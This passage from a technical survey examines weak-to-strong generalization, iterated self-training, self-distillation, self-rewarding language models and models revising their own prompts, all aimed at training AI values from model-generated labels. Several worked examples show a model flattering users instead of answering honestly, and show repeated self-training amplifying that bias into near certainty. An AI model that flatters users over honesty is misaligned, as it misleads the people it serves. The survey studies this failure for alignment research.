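If the student has the supervisor's mixed feature instead, it learns 0.6*y* + 0.49ζ and has an error of 0.40. The gap to the ceiling is zero, but only because true labels would not have helped this student either. Xue and colleagues turned their formula into a score that needs no labels, and it correlated strongly with student error in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 language models. A supervisor with the student's own features gets close to the best possible score. The score can help a developer choose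 among supervisors for a given student, but it doesn't predict whether the student will outperform the chosen supervisor.

Dong and colleagues find that it helps when the student's features differ from the supervisor's, while Xue and colleagues find that a supervisor should cover what the student can express. These findings seem to conflict because the two papers study different errors. If the supervisor's features are good enough and its mistakes come from a small, noisy training set, a student with different features averages the mistakes out. If the supervisor's features miss part of the truth, its labels also lack that part, so the student cannot learn it from them.

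### Shortcuts and rare cases

A judge may use a shortcut that usually works, such as preferring the longer response, and have few training examples in which the shortcut fails. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) extends the theory of shared features to this situation. Its standard illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels partly by whether the background is grass or sand.

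If the minority makes up the same share of the supervisor's true-labelled data as of the pseudolabelled data, and pseudolabels are plentiful, a student with different features always improves on its supervisor. If the shares differ, the student can do worse, even with unlimited pseudolabels.

For example, let minority cases make up 40% of the supervisor's data and 50% of the test data. Let *m* measure how far apart the two groups lie in the supervisor's features, and let *p* be the number of dimensions (plus one) that the supervisor uses to tell them apart. Apart from a common factor, the supervisor's error is *p* + (0.5 − 0.4)²*m*. If the student represents the groups in a completely unrelated way and the minority's share of the pseudolabelled data is *r*, its error is 1 + (*r* − 0.4)²*m*. If the student represents the groups exactly as the supervisor does, the general formula reduces to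 the supervisor's error for every *r*. With *p* = 2 and *m* = 20:

| Student's representation of the groups | Minority share of pseudolabelled data | Supervisor error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the supervisor's | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated to the supervisor's | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Same as the supervisor's | 40% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Same as the supervisor's | 10% | 2.2 | 2.2 |

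At least in this linear setting, a developer who trains an unchanged model on its own labels cannot remove the shortcut by changing the mix of prompts. The mix matters a great deal if the representation has changed.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets with five pretrained networks. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students improved more as the minority's share of the pseudolabelled images rose. When the supervisor had learned from the original data, where the minority made up at most 5%, students still improved on the supervisor if the pseudolabelled images were equally unbalanced, but adding minority images made the gain smaller. A biased supervisor's labels are likely to be worst on rare cases, so extra examples of those cases may not help the student.

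The researchers proposed a remedy that does not require identifying the minority cases. After the first training, they kept the examples on which the student was most confident and retrained it on their pseudolabels, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement less than cross-entropy does. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of model, dataset and minority share, with average relative improvements of 4.3% to 11.7% depending on the dataset. Accuracy on the worst group also rose on the three datasets where the researchers could define one. The tests used minority shares that differed sharply between the two sets of images, and they did not involve value labels or a supervisor with the student's features.

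### Values that the model already represents

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels may draw out knowledge a model gained in pretraining instead of teaching it something new. Two papers from 2026 turn this idea into theorems. If the idea is right, a language model does not have to learn honesty or harmlessness from value labels, because its pretraining data contains a great deal about both. The labels only have to indicate which of the concepts it already represents should guide its answers.

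*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space. In 10,000 dimensions, a student that starts from a random direction has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the correct one. For the hard concepts in the paper, such a student learns nothing even from true labels unless it has far more data. Pretraining starts the student close enough to the correct direction for the labels to move it closer. The proof guarantees this only for starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, but in simulations it worked from as far as 50 degrees away.

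Yao and colleagues' model covers a supervisor that is an earlier version of the student, because the supervisor belongs to the student's class. Training is guaranteed to pull the student towards the target only while the distance between them exceeds φ/μ, where φ bounds the bias that the supervisor's errors add to each training step, and μ here is the strength of the correct pull. A student identical to the supervisor already fits the labels perfectly, so training does not pull it in any direction. The supervisor's own distance from the target is therefore at most φ/μ, if it lies in the region that the proof covers. This inequality alone does not show that the student gets closer to the target than its supervisor, and the full result adds conditions on pretraining, the supervisor and the learning rate. Yao and colleagues describe an initial improvement followed by a plateau determined by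 the supervisor's bias.

They also trained students from hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors and later ones succeeded, with a fairly sudden transition. Success correlated with how clearly a checkpoint represented concepts as directions in its activations, but other abilities also improve during pretraining and could explain the result.

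*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a student learning a reward that is the sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input space. Pretraining has narrowed each direction to a small subspace, and the supervisor's scores help the student find the exact direction within it. The number of examples needed grows roughly as *s*<sup>3/2</sup>, where *s* is the dimension of the subspace. For a subspace of 100 dimensions, this is on the order of 1,000 examples, whereas searching all 10,000 input dimensions would take at least 10,000 examples (both figures ignore constants and logarithms).

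The guaranteed accuracy is limited partly by the supervisor's own error, so the theorem shows that the student finds the right feature efficiently, but not that it represents the feature more accurately than its supervisor. Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student keeps its features for other tasks if those tasks have many more neurons than the one being trained. For value labels, this would mean that training a model on harmlessness need not erase its representation of honesty. In their comparison, fine-tuning on the true reward does damage related features, but it also uses different inputs and omits a transformation of the scores, so weak labels are not necessarily what protects those features. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

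Drawing out existing concepts is risky when several of them fit the labels. A pretrained model probably represents both which response is honest and which response the user would like to hear. Suppose that these two concepts favour different responses in 12 of every 100 comparisons, that honesty is the target, and that the student adopts whichever concept matches more labels. In both rows below, the supervisor mislabels 10 of the 100 comparisons:

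| Where the supervisor's errors lie | Labels matching honesty | Labels matching flattery | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in conflict cases, 7 elsewhere | 90 | 84 | 0 |
| All 10 in conflict cases | 90 | 98 | 12 |

The student corrects every mistake in the first row, where the labels point to honesty. In the second row, the labels point to flattery, and the student becomes less accurate than its supervisor.

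When an earlier version labels the data unaided, its verdicts in the conflict cases depend on the concept it already favours, so training on them reinforces that preference. A written principle against flattery can change those verdicts. In the second row, the judge chose honesty in only 2 of the 12 conflict cases. If the principle raised this number to 5, the labels would contain 7 errors instead of 10, but flattery would still match more labels than honesty, so the student would still make 12 errors. If it raised the number to 7, the student would switch to honesty and make none.

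## Repeated rounds of training on one's own labels

A developer can repeat the cycle, using each version of a model to label data for the next. If one round corrects some of the errors, several rounds might correct most of the rest. The theorems in the earlier sections cover a single round, but applying them repeatedly shows how much of the error more rounds could correct.

### The expansion bound over several rounds

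In the self-training theorem of Wei and colleagues, a student trained on labels from a supervisor with error α has an error of at most 2α/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1), where c is the expansion factor and μ is an upper bound on the share of inputs that have a variant with a different true label. If the student then labels the data for another round, its error bound replaces α in the formula. The figures below come from repeating this step with μ = 0.005. They are derived from the theorem and are not reported in the paper.

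| Round | Bound for c = 6 | Bound for c = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Limit | 0.020 | 0.070 |

Each round multiplies the distance between the bound and its limit by 2/(c − 1), which is 0.4 for c = 6 and 0.8 for c = 3.5. The limit is the error that the formula leaves unchanged:

limit = 2cμ/(c − 3).

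This limit is 4μ for c = 6 and 14μ for c = 3.5, regardless of the first supervisor's error. A supervisor can also start below the limit. For example, with c = 6 and a supervisor error of 0.010, the bound on the next student's error is 0.016, so the theorem doesn't rule out another round making a good model worse.

### Which errors survive

The theorem's premises have to hold again in every round. One premise is that the supervisor mislabels less than a third of each class, but the theorem bounds only the student's overall error. If 10% of responses are unacceptable, a student with an overall error of 0.052 could mislabel more than half of them, and the theorem would not apply to the next round.

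In constitutional training the inputs also change, because each version of the assistant writes new responses for the judge to compare. A judge that mislabels 5% of the old comparisons may do worse on the new ones. Wei and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of self-training on gradually changing data, in which Kumar, Ma and Liang assume that the data change only slightly from one step to the next.

The expansion premise is the hardest to carry over. Training for consistency corrects mistakes that have many correctly labelled neighbours, so the mistakes that remain tend to have few. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, the supervisor made 70 scattered slips, each in a family of ten rewordings, and 30 errors in a closed group about flattery. The 100 mistakes and their neighbours make up 730 comparisons, so the mislabelled set as a whole expands by a factor of 7.3. A developer who measured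 only this number might put c = 7.3 and μ = 0 into the formula and expect the following:

| Round | Error expected from c = 7.3 | Actual error | Expansion of the remaining mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 1 |

The first prediction is nearly right, although the flattery group violates its premise from the start. After one round, only that group is still mislabelled. Its neighbourhood contains no correct labels, so every later student copies its errors. Repeating the same training cannot connect the group's comparisons to correctly labelled ones, though a new kind of variant could.

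The theorem also implies that a second round adds little. This too is a derivation, and it assumes that c is the same in both rounds. Let e be the first student's error, and suppose that the student's mistakes expand enough for the theorem to apply again.

1. By the inequality derived earlier for supervisors, the student changes its answer between variants on at least (c − 1)e/c of the inputs.
2. By the triangle inequality, it disagrees with at least α − e of the original pseudolabels.
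3. The weighted sum that it minimised is therefore at least (c + 1)/(c − 1) × (α − e) + 2e.
4. For the target function, the same sum is at most (c + 1)/(c − 1) × α + 2cμ/(c − 1). The student's sum cannot be higher, which gives e ≤ 2cμ/(c − 3).

This is the limit of the repeated bound, and the student reaches it in one round. With c = 6 and μ = 0.005, either the first student is wrong on at most 2% of the inputs, or its mistakes do not expand enough for a second round. The gradual decline in the first table comes from slack in the one-round bound, not from corrections that later students are guaranteed to make. Further rounds could still help if real training does not find the minimiser at the first attempt.

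### A second projection changes nothing

For squared loss, the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues models training as a projection onto the student's function class. After one round, the labels come from a function in that class, so a second student from the same class reproduces them exactly. Its misfit is therefore zero, and so is the gain the theorem guarantees.

In the film-review example with the target *u*, the first student learns *u* + 0.6*z*, which has an error of 0.36. All later students that can use *u* and *z* learn the same function.

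Another correction requires a new representation. Suppose the next student can use *u* and *z*′, where *z*′ also has a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with *z*. For example, *z* might record whether a review has many words and *z*′ whether it has many sentences. The closest this student can get to *u* + 0.6*z* is *u* + 0.48*z*′, which has an error of 0.23. If developers keep alternating between the two representations, the error falls to 0.15 in the next round and then to 0.09. An error that both representations can express exactly would never shrink.

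Both classes here contain the target. If the second class contained only an approximation of *u*, with a correlation of 0.9, switching to it and back would turn *u* into 0.81*u*, so each switch would remove some of the truth along with the errors.

### Repeated self-distillation

In practice, a trained model rarely reproduces its labels exactly, because training also favours simple functions. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies what happens when this small difference accumulates. In self-distillation, a model's predictions on its training inputs become the labels for a new model with the same architecture. The first model learns from the original labels, and each later model learns only from the previous model's predictions.

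In their setting, training finds the smoothest function whose mean squared difference from the labels is at most a tolerance ε. If ε were zero, every round would return the same model, just as with repeated projection. For a positive ε, think of the labels as a sum of patterns that range from smooth to jagged. Each round multiplies every pattern by

*d*/(*d* + *λ*),

where *d* is larger for smoother patterns and *λ* is the strength of the regularization. The jagged patterns shrink fastest, so the model effectively uses fewer and fewer patterns.

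A small example shows why this helps at first. The truth consists of a smooth pattern with weight 1, and noise in the labels adds a jagged pattern with weight 0.6. Each round of training multiplies the smooth pattern by 0.9 and the jagged one by 0.5:

| Model | Smooth pattern (true weight 1) | Jagged pattern (true weight 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original labels | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
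| After round 1 of self-distillation | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.059 |
| After round 2 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.079 |
| After round 3 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.120 |

The first round removes more noise than signal. Later rounds have little noise left to remove but keep removing signal. The example holds *λ* fixed, but in the theory *λ* grows from round to round, which speeds up the loss. Once the mean square of the labels has fallen to ε, the zero function fits them within the tolerance, and every later model outputs zero. Mobahi and colleagues prove a minimum number of rounds before this collapse. If the labels' root-mean-square size is 100 times √ε and the largest *d* is ten times the smallest, training can go at least nine rounds without collapsing.

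They tested the prediction over more than ten rounds, using two kinds of neural network on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image collections. Test accuracy rose at first and later declined. Stopping training early did not have the same effect. Models trained from scratch to the same training loss as the self-distilled ones had different test accuracy. The theory predicts this difference because loosening the tolerance in a single round doesn't reduce the number of patterns in the same way.

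Repeated training on value labels can change which response scores higher, because it shrinks some features more than others. But it favours smooth patterns whether or not they are true. If a preference for flattering responses appears across thousands of labels, it is probably a smooth pattern and would outlast many rarer distinctions that are correct.

Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, reached a more favourable conclusion by bringing the original labels back in every round. In their version, the new model minimises

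ξ × (loss on the previous model's predictions) + (1 − ξ) × (loss on the original labels),

plus a penalty on large weights. Mobahi and colleagues' procedure corresponds to ξ = 1. If the developer can choose a different ξ for each round, additional rounds never hurt, because a suitable choice reproduces the result of fewer rounds. In the example above, ξ ≈ −1.3 in the first round and ξ ≈ 5.9 in the second would remove the jagged pattern and restore the smooth one to exactly 1.

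Pareek and colleagues prove that repeated self-distillation can greatly reduce error in linear regression. Let *r* be the number of independent directions in the data, *n* the number of examples and σ² the variance of the label noise. For a certain family of problems, *r* rounds with the best weights have an error of at most σ²/*n*, while ordinary ridge regression has an error of at least 0.98*r*σ²/*n*. The proven minimum error for a single round is about *r*σ²/(517*n*), so the theorem guarantees that *r* rounds beat one only when *r* exceeds 517. This family also favours self-distillation, because the true coefficient vector lies entirely along the direction in which the data vary most. On real regression tasks, repeated self-distillation reduced the test error by up to 47%.

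This improvement requires the original labels in every round, as well as the model's own labels, and the developer needs held-out labels to choose the weights. The theory also assumes that the original labels equal the truth plus random noise. If the people or model that wrote the first value labels consistently favoured flattery, the procedure would treat that preference as part of the truth and recover it more accurately.

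### Guarantees for self-rewarding language models

A self-rewarding language model writes responses, scores them and trains on the scores, and the resulting model repeats the process. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents finite-sample guarantees for this loop. In its setup, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, not a judgment based on written principles. Responses the model was already likely to write therefore get higher rewards.

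Each round has three steps:

1. Draw *n* prompts and sample two responses to each from the current model.
2. Compute the difference between the two rewards.
3. Train the next model to match these differences, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model.

If training matched the differences exactly for all responses, it would raise every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescale the results to add up to 1. The most likely response would stay the most likely and gain probability in every round. Suppose a model slightly prefers a flattering response to an honest one, and honesty is the target. With β = 1, the probabilities would be:

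| Rounds | Flattering response | Honest response | Other responses (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The guarantees concern how reliably the model becomes confident when it sees only *n* sampled pairs. Fu and colleagues measure the model's initial confidence by the policy condition number κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that probability is 0.5 for every prompt, κ = 2. For long responses, κ can be very large. If the most likely word has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the resulting sequence has a probability of about 0.00003. If that sequence is the most likely response, κ would be about 38,000.

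One round may not be enough when κ is large. Fu and colleagues prove that every single-round algorithm has hard cases in which the new model still gives its most likely answer a probability of at most ½ on a share of prompts of order √(κ₀/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the model class. Here κ₀ is the initial model's condition number. When *n* is no larger than κ₀, this share does not become small.

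The theorem for *T* rounds makes these assumptions:

- The model class contains the best solution to the penalized training objective.
- Every model in the sequence gives its favourite response to every prompt a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above zero.
- The logarithms of the probabilities of the favourite and the runner-up always differ by at least a margin γ.
- The penalty strength β is at most of order 1/√*n*.

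The share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less is then, up to constants and logarithms, at most

[1/(γδ√*n*)] × [1/√*p* + √κ₀/(1 + √(*np*))^((*T* − 1)/2)].

The bound falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many pairs per round. The second term in the brackets contains the initial model's condition number and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues think this explains why self-rewarding works, since a poor initial model soon makes little difference.

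The definitions of *p* and κ₀ make the result weaker than it looks. Because *p* is the lowest confidence over all prompts and all rounds, including the initial model's, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*p*. Even after one round, the term for the initial model is therefore no larger than the permanent term 1/√*p*, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. For *n* = 10,000, *p* = 0.04, κ₀ = 25, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the formula without its constants gives 0.40 after one round, 0.24 after two and 0.21 after three, with a limit of 0.20. A poor initial model also makes *p* small, which raises that limit.

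The theorem bounds how often the final model lacks confidence in its own most likely response. True reward doesn't appear in the theorem, so a model that flatters every user with probability 0.99 satisfies it as well as an honest model does. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds align the model with its own confident outputs rather than with an outside preference. They also call the process a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the theorem doesn't support that claim, and in the table above the loop turns a slight bias into near certainty.

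They extend the guarantee to models that compute probabilities from a linear score of fixed features, but leave full transformers to future work.

### Sharpening

The earlier *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) is more explicit about where the gain comes from. It assumes that a model cannot create information it doesn't already have. The model can still improve because language models are often better at recognising a good response than at writing one. Training "sharpens" the model by shifting probability towards the responses it rates highly, which would otherwise take a lot of computation to find each time someone asks a question.

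Suppose each prompt has one right and one wrong response. On 80% of prompts the model gives the right response a probability of 0.6, and on the other 20% a probability of 0.4. When it samples its answers, it is right 56% of the time. If it uses its own probabilities as the score, complete sharpening makes it always right on the 80% and always wrong on the 20%. Another round changes nothing, because the model already puts all its probability on one response to each prompt.

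The model could do better by training on judgements that differ from these probabilities. If it recognises the right response on half of the remaining prompts when comparing the two responses side by side, sharpening towards those judgements would raise its accuracy to 90%. The written principles in constitutional training can lead the model to such judgements, but it still cannot correct the cases it misjudges.

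Huang and colleagues compare two ways of sharpening: reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own highly rated responses. They prove that no method does better than supervised fine-tuning in the worst case, provided that the initial model has sufficient coverage, meaning that it already gives good responses enough probability. Reinforcement learning does not need this coverage because it can find good responses by exploring during training. Fu and colleagues describe the sharpening theory as limited to a single round and present their own work as extending it to many. In both theories, training increases the probability of responses that the model rates highly, whether or not those ratings are right.

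### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Two experiments from 2026 followed models through many rounds of self-revision that changed the text of a prompt but not the model's weights. No student learned from pseudolabels, so there was no misfit or disagreement to measure, and the results relate to the bounds only indirectly.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Every run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. The experiment's instructions either set no goal, asked the model to make itself happier, or asked for a "better" version without defining the word. Each model did three runs in each condition, for a total of 54 runs and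 3,727 test conversations.

Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on the goal. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, Opus usually within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run past the usual limit of 20 rounds, and at round 101 the model was still adding material such as frameworks for calming people in a crisis.

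Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and remained through more than 100 revisions, although the wording kept changing. This is weak evidence that values would persist through repeated training. The same network wrote every version of a prompt without being retrained, so its trained preferences could reappear each time even if the previous prompt had no influence. Stroganov notes that the analysis measures the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. One part of the study compared answers written under successive prompts, but the model that wrote the answers also judged them.

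The other experiment measured results with an outside score. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions. At the start of each session, the model read a short statement of values. "Openness" favoured bold changes, "conservation" was its opposite, and two other statements covered self-enhancement and self-transcendence. In the main experiments, the statement stayed the same throughout. In a follow-up on one programming-contest problem, the model could revise it in every session. The scores are averages over ten runs on 150 hidden test cases:

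| Initial values | Fixed | Revised by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Revision reduced the gap between the best and worst values to about a third of its original size. Of the four changes, only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. The average over the four rows fell only slightly, from about 547,400 to 545,800, so revision made the starting values matter less without improving the programs overall.

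The statements also grew to several times their original length, and most became specific to the task. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to design the values. The model could check its program against a scorer in every session, outside feedback that a model training only on its own value labels lacks. Even so, runs that started with the openness statement did better when the model could not change it.
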